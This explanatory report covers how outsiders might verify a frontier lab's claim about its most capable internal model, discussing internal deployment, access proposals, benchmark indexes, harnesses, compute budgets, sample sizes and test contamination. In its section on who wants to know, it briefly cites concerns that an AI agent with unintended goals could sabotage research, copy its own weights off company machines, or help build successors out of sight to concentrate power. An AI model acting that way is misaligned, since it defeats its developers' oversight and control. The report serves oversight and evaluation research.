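# Verifying which AI model is the most capable inside a lab

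## Why outsiders ask which model in a lab is the strongest

Companies that develop frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually have more models than they sell. Some of the unreleased models are unfinished or experimental. Others are stronger than anything a customer can buy, and the company's staff may use them for months before they are released, if they ever are. Because outsiders cannot see these models, they mostly have to take a developer's word for which one is its most capable. Checking such a claim draws on AI testing, cryptography and auditing. It is difficult because the developer does not want to reveal its models and the testers do not want to reveal their test.

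### How a developer comes to hold many models

For practical purposes, a model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can run the model. Training takes weeks or months, and the developer saves a copy of the weights at intervals, partly so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the work. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model, usually a little different in ability from the one before.

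The developer can then make several variants from one checkpoint. The first long phase of training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, and further training turns it into an assistant. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the safety organization Apollo Research, describes it as normal practice to experiment with base models and with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Neither kind is released to the public. With smaller and cheaper versions, and versions trained further for a single kind of task, one training run can leave a company with dozens of things it could fairly call a model.

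People use a model as part of a system that also includes its harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions), its settings and its computing budget. The same weights can therefore be less capable outside the company than inside. Stix and colleagues expect internal systems to have different and possibly lighter safeguards, since safeguards often reduce capability. They also think it plausible that these systems will have more computing power and access to the company's own code. They call this speculative, because almost nobody outside has seen an internal system in use.

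They define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that develops it, and they see two commercial reasons for it to grow. First, a model that can do the work of AI researchers may earn a company more by speeding up work on its next model than by answering customers' questions. Second, if the first company to reach some level of capability takes most of the market, it gains little by selling its rivals the model it used to get there.

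By 2026, caution and politics had also become reasons to delay releasing models. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a blog essay critical of such delays, cites Anthropic's own decision to hold back Claude Mythos, US export controls that delayed Claude Fable, and a government restriction on the public release of GPT-5.6. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a proposal from the AI safety community, predicts that delays will lengthen, mostly because governments now take part in release decisions and move slowly. Revenue, however, gives labs a reason to release. When a reader of the proposal asked how labs could keep growing without releasing better models, its author put the chance of a permanent end to wide release at perhaps 10%, calling it plausible rather than likely.

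### Strong models that stayed inside

There is little early evidence, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. Stix and colleagues could find only a few cases. The clearest is GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. They also cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

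Anthropic deployed the first version of Claude Mythos, Claude Mythos Preview, internally on 24 February 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* records that the public still could not use it four months later. The model was not fully secret, because outsiders knew it existed and Anthropic had given selected partners access through Project Glasswing. According to a comment under *Model access for third-parties*, those partners were organizations with critical cyber infrastructure, and having the best security was not enough to be included.

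The third case is a model that still has no public name. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved a famous open problem about the motion of fluids. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* quotes OpenAI's description of the model behind it as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", the flagship that OpenAI had begun to release five days before the announcement. A chart gave some support to the comparison. On a selected set of open mathematics problems, the internal model reached a pass rate of nearly 48%, about three times Astra's best, as reported in Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026).

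A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released a large batch of results from the internal model and wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model. The batch held 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, out of roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the model's name. On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the model as not public, almost three months after OpenAI first used it on the Navier–Stokes problem.

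These manuscripts are unusually good evidence of what a hidden model can do, because outsiders can check some of them without trusting the company. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The other results are less certain. Infobae reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers after experts found a significant error, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. But even a flawless proof shows only that some system produced it with some amount of computing. It doesn't support the comparison with Astra or show whether OpenAI has a third model that is better than both.

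Later announcements left even more doubt about which model had been used. On 26 October OpenAI credited a result on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics to what Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* calls "one of its unreleased models". That description leaves unclear whether it was the model behind the October manuscripts. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. He did not say which version, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out. Independent mathematicians soon ran the proof through several Lean checkers and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most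 famous problem*. Outsiders could therefore confirm the proof within a day or so without knowing which model had helped to write it.

### Who wants to know

Safety testers have the most direct interest in knowing which model is the strongest, because a model can be dangerous before its public release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, argued this in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), when most safety policies centered on tests before public release. Thieves can take the weights as soon as they exist, and employees can misuse a model that nobody outside knows about. An AI agent with unintended goals could also sabotage research or copy its own weights off the company's machines. METR therefore asked labs to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest, and to forecast them before training.

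If METR is right, testing the model a lab sells is of limited use while the lab is using a stronger one internally. The tester needs to examine the strongest model, or at least know that it exists.

Governments want the answer for security and oversight. Stix and colleagues worry that a company's models could build their own successors out of sight, letting the models or a few people gather power before anyone can react. They recommend that companies describe a system's capabilities and safety measures to selected staff and government agencies before using it internally, and suggest governments could offer energy and better security in return. Laws have begun to require some disclosure, though California's SB 53 ties its transparency report to a model's public release.

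Rivals also want to know, and they rely partly on rumor. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own account, according to which the company started its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after hearing that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Rumor would be a poor basis for a treaty or an industry agreement to slow down, because each party's restraint depends on that of the others.

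Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, worries most about concentrated power. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expects companies to lengthen that period once their models can automate research, because they will fear a public backlash and competitors. A few dozen people would then judge whether the most powerful AI systems were trustworthy, and they could use those systems to take control of a government.

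Scientists joined this list in 2026. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the mathematicians' advisory group OpenAI consulted about its October release asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that the scientific community cannot use.

### Proposals to open up internal models

The most demanding proposal, internal model transparency, would require a lab that deploys a model to its own staff to serve the same model to researchers at other labs. This is meant to weaken the incentive to race. If one lab has the best coding model and a competitor has the best data for scientific research, the first lab can currently use its coding model to build a better science model and lead in both fields. Under the rule, the competitor could combine the same coding model with its own data and build the better science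 model. Automating AI research would then give a lab less private advantage, so labs would presumably spend less on it. Outside safety teams could also examine models that only their makers can see now.

Part of the argument for the rule is that an inspector would only have to confirm that a model available inside one lab is also available to the others, without watching data centers or researchers. That seems too optimistic. The check is easy for a model the inspector knows about, but confirming that the lab serves *every* internal model requires a full list, which the lab itself writes. The proposal does not resolve how to stop a lab from serving a weakened version or charging absurd prices. According to the proposal itself, verifying any rule on internal deployment also takes more technical capacity than the US government has. The rule would have a short-term drawback too, since it would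 help lagging companies back into the race.

*Model access for third-parties* argues that labs should share their best internal models with outside safety researchers, auditors and similar groups. It leaves aside access for the public, trailing labs and governments. It lists five possible causes of the gap between insiders and outsiders. A lab may never release the model, release it late, add safeguards to the public version that don't apply to its own staff, set prices too high or rate limits too low for outsiders, or withhold the means of adapting the model to a task. The paper argues that access is urgent because a fixed delay puts outsiders further behind as progress accelerates. Based on figures from one forecasting model, in June 2028 insiders would do software research 2.8 times faster with AI help, while outsiders with a model three months older would do it perhaps twice as fast.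 By May 2029, with the same delay, the speedup would be 1,700 times for insiders and 84 times for outsiders. These numbers are speculative, and the paper warns that they probably overstate the gap for the kind of work outsiders do.

The discussion under the proposal shows how little anyone can say about evaluators' access. A participant familiar with METR's work wrote that, to their knowledge, METR had made no public statement about its levels of access, except for models whose evaluations it had already published. Another gave two reasons an evaluator might stay silent, which were that special access makes it a target for hackers and that other groups will pester the lab for the same terms. Several readers found this unconvincing and thought it clearly bad if evaluators could not complain in public. One participant observed that outsiders are relying solely on the labs' goodwill. No one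 can confirm that outsiders have the same access as insiders without knowing what access insiders have.

Kokotajlo's remedy bears most directly on which model is a lab's strongest. Once a company reached certain benchmark scores, it would post a public leaderboard with its best internal result on every capability of interest. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to all the models it still used internally, and publish its case for believing them safe. A commenter objected that this would leak a great deal to competitors, who could see which research directions work and train their own models on the outputs (known as distillation). On misuse, the reply was that monitoring and the limited number of researchers would contain most of it. Another commenter doubted that openness would solve the underlying problem, since power would still lie with whoever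 chose the goals of the most advanced systems. Kokotajlo wants his reporting rules to ensure that a company can't develop models in secret without breaking a promise. That is a real gain, but somebody still has to notice the breach, and outsiders can't tell from the leaderboard alone whether the company has left out its best model.

*Beware delaying public deployment* proposes a different way to narrow the gap between a lab's internal and public models. It favors releasing models that can automate AI research, or nearly can, to the public before using them internally for that research. The main counterarguments it considers are that terrorists or criminals could misuse the models and that release helps competitors.

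### What each side keeps secret

The developer, or model owner, has the most to lose. Stix and colleagues name weights, architecture (the design of the network) and training methods as what a spy would want. Stolen weights are the worst loss, because the thief can run the model at once and no one can take it back. Release plans are commercially sensitive, and sometimes a model's existence is sensitive too. METR grants that hiding a model's existence gives "some degree of security through obscurity", though it argues for more openness.

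How much the owner gives away depends on the kind of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access also lets the evaluator see the model's weights or the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Some access falls in between, such as an interface that lets outsiders train the model further without holding its weights. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* considers this deeper access especially important for people who study models rather than just use them, but warns that even a training interface might leak valuable know-how.

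The evaluator also has secrets, mainly its prompts and scoring rules. An owner who sees them can train a model on the prompts or teach it to produce whatever earns points, and a high score then means very little. Some prompts are also dangerous to circulate, such as those that probe knowledge of biological weapons. In an ordinary black-box test, the evaluator sends its prompts to the owner's servers, where the owner can read them. One side therefore has to give up some secrecy unless the parties use something like the double-blind arrangement that OpenMined, a nonprofit, has piloted.

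### Five claims in one sentence

The statement "this is our most capable model" contains five claims, each of which can be false even if the other four are true.

1. The parties have an agreed measure of capability.
2. Every candidate took the test at its best.
3. The model that took the test is the one the developer names.
4. The list of candidates leaves out no model that could have ranked first.
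5. The result is still true when somebody relies on it.

OpenAI compared its internal model with Astra on a selected set of open mathematics problems. A model that leads on those problems may not lead in biology or in running a business, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematics still struggle to plan a wedding. A customer or a regulator might care about a different ranking.

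A model's performance also depends on the resources it is given. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project used about 10,000 agents in parallel and cost millions of dollars, according to Free Press Journal. A test that gave one model such resources and another model a single attempt would mostly measure the difference in resources. An owner could make a model look weaker simply by giving it fewer resources.

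The identity of the tested model is, in principle, easier to verify. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. If the owner publishes the hash of a model's weights, anyone able to recompute it can tell if the owner later passes off different weights as the same model. The mathematicians faced a related problem with the proof itself. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Readers therefore could not treat the computer's check of the code as a check of the paper, although Hansen thinks the code does represent a solution.

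A lab's strongest model can change quickly. According to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*, OpenAI had been training its new internal model since 28 August and by 1 September had seen enough improvement to try it on the Millennium problems. Astra's release began on 3 September. By OpenAI's own account, a certificate naming Astra as its strongest model would probably have been out of date on the day Astra came out.

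Checking that a lab has listed all its models is a different kind of problem from checking the models on the list. When the lab submits a model, a careful evaluator with the right tools can establish which weights ran, on which questions, and with what score. Those checks can't reveal a checkpoint that the lab never mentioned. To rule one out, the evaluator needs evidence about the lab as a whole, such as where its computing power went and what its staff were using.

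## What it means for one model to be the most capable

An outside evaluator who has a complete list of a lab's models and can run all of them must still decide what to measure before naming the most capable, and that decision often changes the answer. The best public evidence for this comes from comparisons between companies, because outsiders have scores for released models. The same difficulties arise among a single lab's variants.

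### Two tests with different winners

OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, and Astra scored 57.2%, both with tools. The order reverses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports 62.7% for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and 30.16% for Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra's score comes from the "max" effort setting, while ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at "high", but Astra still led at high with 54.8%.

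A cautious evaluator could say that model A outranks model B only if A does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it can leave some pairs unranked, as it does Astra and Opus 5. A partial order may also have no single top model, as is the case when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is added to the comparison. In OpenAI's table, Fable 5.1 scores higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam but lower on research mathematics. It scores higher than Opus 5 on one coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, but lower on another, DeepSWE. None of the three outranks either of the others, so this rule can't identify the strongest.

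Even when the rule does produce a winner, losing a single further test is enough to undo the ranking. Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test in OpenAI's table for which both had a score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, then ran its own tests and found Astra about 45 rating points below Sol on GDPval-AA v2, a test of economically valuable office work. On DeepSWE, it scored Astra at 68% and Sol at 72%, whereas OpenAI had reported 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for Sol. No later test can restore a ranking once it is lost, so an evaluator who keeps adding tests will tend to end up with fewer pairs of models that the rule can rank.

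Most tests rank models in broadly similar orders. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. If scores follow a bell curve, two tests with that correlation would order a little under one in four pairs of models differently. The disagreement is probably worse among a lab's top candidates, which are close in ability, than in a sample that mixes weak and strong models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the same data as dominated by one general dimension, plus a leftover pattern jokingly named after Anthropic's Claude models.

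### Combining tests into one index

An evaluator who needs a single winner has to choose a rule for combining test scores, usually a weighted average. For example, two tests rank Astra and Opus 5 in opposite orders. Opus 5 leads by 6.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam and trails by 32.5 on the other test, so it comes first only if Humanity's Last Exam gets more than about 84% of the weight. Whenever each of two models beats the other on at least one test, either can come first under some set of weights, so a lab that sets the weights can often determine which model wins.

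The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to avoid this by estimating from the data how much each benchmark reveals. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula at its center:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. When a model's capability increases from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore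 much better at separating models near that level, but worse at separating models far above or below that level, because they all score close to 100% or 0%.

A program fits C, D and α together to all the scores. Few models have taken every test, but enough have taken the same ones for this to work. If models that took two tests did worse on the first, the program rates the first as harder and adjusts for that when scoring a model that took only that one. It produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores the other models relative to them. The paper that introduced the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), had funding from Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, though Epoch owns the index and publishes the code.

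In September the ECI did rank the models in a single order. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts Astra at 166, Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. A two-point lead is small for this index. When Epoch AI listed Gemini 3 Pro at 154, for example, the score's interval ran from 151.5 to 158.4. If Astra's interval is about as wide, the index is weak evidence about which of the top two is better.

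Because the ECI is a single number, it also doesn't show what each model is good at. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model can be excellent in its field and still get a low ECI. Values also shift when new results are added, even for models whose own benchmark scores haven't changed. Developers may also report only their flattering results, or train toward particular benchmarks. Epoch reduces the problem of selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. Neither source is available for an unreleased model unless its owner grants access, so the index would depend on whatever the owner chose to report.

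Epoch's entry rule creates another problem for internal models. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after the benchmarks are adjusted to a common scale. The rule is meant to exclude models that the benchmarks measure poorly. It would also exclude a model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark, which is the kind of model an outsider would want to know about.

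Indexes also change as their makers replace old tests. On version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which OpenAI quoted at Astra's launch, Opus 5 led Astra by 63.1 to 61.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) then dropped a science test that the best models had mastered, added two tests of professional work and gave more weight to questions that developers can't see. A few days later it replaced a coding test with a newer version and added a test on automating office workflows. These changes look sensible, but on the resulting version 4.3 Astra led Opus 5 by 53 to 51, although neither model had changed.

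The choice of tests also reflects someone's view of what matters. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, launched its own composite test, GDPx, in November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that they deliberately left out government and real estate in favor of fields where they expect frontier AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and AI research itself. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor OpenAI had released earlier that month, ranked first, although they judged it bad at software engineering. A customer who mainly wants software would have little use for that ranking.

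### Ranking by one field, or by a line to cross

For many purposes, it is better to ask which model is the most capable in a particular domain. A government worried about cyberattacks, for example, can ask which model is the best at them and ignore unrelated abilities. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The leading model can differ between domains. In Lee's figures, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

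The cybersecurity version draws on 34 additional benchmarks, because the general index contains almost none in that field. It can rank a model that has too few ordinary benchmark scores for the general index. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a cybersecurity score but no general one. If the owner of an unreleased model permits only a few tests, a ranking in one field may be the only one available.

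Ranking models by field can miss a danger in a field that nobody chose to rank. A lab might truthfully report that its flagship model leads in cybersecurity, while a less prominent model with further training in biology is far better than the flagship at designing viruses. An evaluator could require a separate ranking for every field of concern, but would then usually get several "most capable" models instead of one.

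Evaluators can avoid ranking models by setting a threshold, which describes an ability, and checking whether each model has that ability. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, uses thresholds, and the company announced that Astra meets the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A threshold may be enough for deciding on precautions, because every model that meets it needs them, regardless of rank.

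A threshold can't be used to rank models that fall on the same side of it. Epoch tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI in November, on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. That result is informative about the state of AI, but it doesn't distinguish the best of the six models from the weakest. Likewise, two models that both exceed a danger threshold could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

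### A model is only part of a system

ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for the same Astra weights, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between Astra's score and Opus 5's. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, a minimal setup that is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for long tasks. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using earlier work.

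ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts, and recorded what each run cost.

| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50 | $23 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38 | $21 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48 | $19 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41 | $19 |
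| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37 | $18 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26 | $17 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness (the software around the model) with the effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also traces a misleading comparison that spread after the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra still did far better than Sol, but about 37 points of the advertised gap came from the harness.

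OpenAI had complained about this in July, when Sol was its best model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited the gain to retaining the model's reasoning and compressing its history. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that with those settings Sol beat Opus 5, and ARC Prize answered that it uses one standard approach for its scores so that comparisons are fair. A shared harness is better for comparing companies, but it can leave out abilities that a model has in everyday use.

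The conflict is milder inside one lab, because the owner can run all its models in its own harness. Staff presumably work with something closer to the Provider Adapter than to the Standard harness, so a claim about what the lab can do should rest on results from the lab's own tools. The comparison is still somewhat unfair if the lab built a feature for its newest model. With Astra, for example, OpenAI introduced a new way of keeping notes in Codex, its coding tool, and an older model might use it poorly.

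Safeguards are also part of the system. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, but Fable has strong protections against misuse and Mythos goes to organizations that apply for it. Astra was likewise tested on cybersecurity without the safeguards of the public version, which refuses the more advanced tasks. A lab could therefore truthfully say that it has no better weights than the ones it sells, even though its staff use a much more capable system. A claim about the "most capable model" is too vague to check unless it specifies whether it means the weights or the whole system, and a law that used the phrase would need to define it.

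### Should a bigger budget count?

Computing budget raises the same problem more clearly. Suppose model A beats model B when each gets a dollar of compute per question, but B wins when it gets a hundred dollars and A still gets one. It is unclear whether B is then the most capable model in the lab.

If the question is what the lab can do now, B should count, provided the lab actually runs it on that budget. An attack on a power grid does the same harm however much computing it took. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, which used thousands of agents, suggests that labs will use a lot of computing when the goal is valuable enough. Equal budgets make more sense if the question is which training run produced the better model. For stolen weights, the relevant budget is the thief's. A practical evaluator would probably test at both an ordinary budget and the largest the lab uses, since a different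 model may lead at each.

Giving a weaker model more computing doesn't always close the gap. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%, so even with four attempts it solved far fewer tasks than Astra did with one. But the extra attempts added 11 to 13 percentage points to each model's score, and a gain of that size could put the weaker of two closely matched models ahead if only that model received it.

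The budget should be in dollars, tokens or hours, because the names of effort settings don't reliably indicate how much a run will cost. On the Standard harness, Astra's run at low effort cost about $12,000 more than its run at max and scored 45 points lower, probably because a model that plans badly wastes many more moves. Models with equal scores can also differ in cost. Artificial Analysis scored both Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Under a limit of $4 per task, Fable 5.1 would have to run at a cheaper setting and would presumably score lower than Astra.

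Companies' own comparisons often mix these conditions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it announced a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Astra ran at its xhigh setting and Fable 5.2 ran at its maximum, which cost about twenty times as much per task. The cost difference favors OpenAI's claim, if anything, but the two scores cover different sets of tasks. Astra's covers all 122, while Fable's covers only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model stepped in.

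### How many questions a comparison needs

Even when the test, harness and budget are fixed, a difference between two models' scores may be due to chance. A test contains only a sample of the possible questions, and a slightly different sample would give slightly different scores.

Suppose model A gets 62% on 200 questions and model B gets 58% on another 200 of the same kind. The standard error of a score p on n questions, which measures its typical random variation, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. This is about 3.4 points for A and 3.5 for B. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so A's lead is 4 points, plus or minus 9.6. The data are quite compatible with B being the better model.

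Halving the error takes four times as many questions, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. Each model has to answer about 1,150 questions for an observed lead of 4 points to produce an interval that excludes zero. A test of that size would still miss a true lead of 4 points about half the time, because the observed lead will come out smaller than the true one about that often. An 80% chance of detecting the lead takes about 2,350 questions per model.

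Many current tests are much smaller, such as GDPx, which has 206 tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, if every task were pass or fail and the two models' results were independent, scores near 60% would leave an uncertainty of about 12 or 13 points around OpenAI's 5.5-point lead. The real uncertainty is smaller because the test gives partial credit and both models were tested on mostly the same tasks, but calculating it requires the results for each task.

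An evaluator needs far fewer questions if it gives both models the same ones and compares the results question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't contribute to the difference. Suppose A alone is right on 12% of the questions and B alone on 8%. The lead is again 4 points, but now about 480 questions are enough for the interval to exclude zero. If the models disagree less often, with A alone right on 7% and B alone on 3%, about 240 are enough. Checkpoints from the same training run probably make many of the same mistakes, so this method should work especially well inside a lab.

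When a lab compares many candidates, the top score also tends to overstate that model's ability. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally able, each with a true score of 50%, and each takes its own test of 200 questions, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true score, at around 56.6%. The lab will then have a "best" checkpoint that scored 6.6 points too high by chance and is no better than the other 19.

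If all 20 checkpoints answer the same questions, they share some of the luck, so the winner's score is less exaggerated. The exaggeration is about 4.2 points when the checkpoints disagree with each other on a fifth of the questions. Testing the winner again on fresh questions removes it, and the expected score falls back to 50%. Choosing the best of several settings calls for the same caution. OpenAI notes that the scores in its Astra table are "the maximum at any effort". The 99.9% score was the best of six runs in OpenAI's harness, and the run at the highest effort scored 98.6%. The difference is too small to matter there, but it could decide a close race.

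### A version of the claim that someone could test

Given these difficulties, the claim "This is our most capable model" has to be narrowed to be defensible. The owner can instead claim that no system on its declared list exceeds the named one by more than a stated margin, on a stated test, at a stated budget. For example, it could claim that no listed system scores more than 3 points higher on a particular test when each runs in an agreed harness with at most $5 of computing per task.

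The margin is there because no finite test can show that two systems are exactly equal. Its size should depend on how large a difference would change the reader's decisions. A safety agency might not care about a 3-point gap on a general exam but care very much about the same gap on a test of building weapons. If it cares about several fields, it needs a separate claim for each.

The burden of proof also matters. If the claim stands unless a rival is clearly better, an owner benefits from a short, noisy test, because such a test rarely shows a clear difference. The evaluator should instead calculate the largest plausible lead for each rival given the data, and accept the claim only if every one of those leads is below the margin. If a rival is exactly as good as the named system and the two disagree on a fifth of the questions, a 200-question test at 95% confidence would still leave a rival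 lead of about 5 points plausible, so the claim would fail a 3-point margin. An 80% chance of passing would require about 1,400 questions. With 20 such rivals, the test would need even more, because one unlucky comparison is enough to reject the claim.

The owner should name its system before the test begins, or the evaluator should use questions that played no part in choosing it. Otherwise, the owner could pick a checkpoint that scored well by luck, and that score would overstate its capability. The test also won't measure what it appears to measure if a model saw the answers in training or if nobody tried to get the best performance out of a rival model.

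Several models can count as the most capable at once. If a lab has five checkpoints that score within a point or two of each other, it can truthfully present any of them as its most capable. For most purposes, the evaluator needs to know how capable the lab's best models are, and any of the five would show that to within a point or two.

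## Measuring what a model can do at its best

An evaluator can run a test exactly as designed and still rank two models in the wrong order, because a score can be higher or lower than a model's real ability. The direction of the error depends partly on the developer's motives. A developer seeking customers or prestige benefits from scores that are too high, while one hiding a strong model or trying to stay below a threshold that triggers safety duties benefits from scores that are too low. The same company can have both motives, for example if it wants its flagship model to score high on coding tests and low on tests of dangerous biology skills.

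The owner can make a false claim that one model is the lab's best look true by inflating that model's score or lowering the scores of the others. Lowering a score is probably easier, since even a very capable model will fail if someone sets it up badly.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means a test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the web and people post tests there.

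To measure the effect, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small language models from scratch. They mixed between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into the training data. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. But scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, which showed that the models had not learned mathematics.

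Memorization began well before it affected the scores. The researchers also measured each model's loss on the reference solutions, which is lower the better the model predicts the text. Loss usually falls as the training compute C grows, roughly according to

loss = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where C₀ and α are constants fitted to the data, and E is the loss that would remain however much compute went into training. For clean training data, the estimate of E was 3.594. With a single copy of the test in the data, almost all the models achieved a lower loss than that. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of extra compute on clean data could have matched the effect of that one copy. But the curve rests on only five model sizes, the largest with 344 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation.

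It is also unclear how much this applies to frontier models. In the experiment, 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of the largest model's training data. A test is unlikely to reach that share by accident in a frontier model's far larger training data. Training for longer on fresh text also weakened the effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and a developer that wanted to cheat could repeat the test more often.

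When the researchers made contaminated models choose their words more randomly, scores fell by a factor of about two at low contamination and up to 40 at high contamination. A model has probably memorized answers if its score falls sharply under more randomness or when the numbers in the questions are changed.

Frontier models memorize some test material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a popular set of 500 programming tasks drawn from public software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the problem description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

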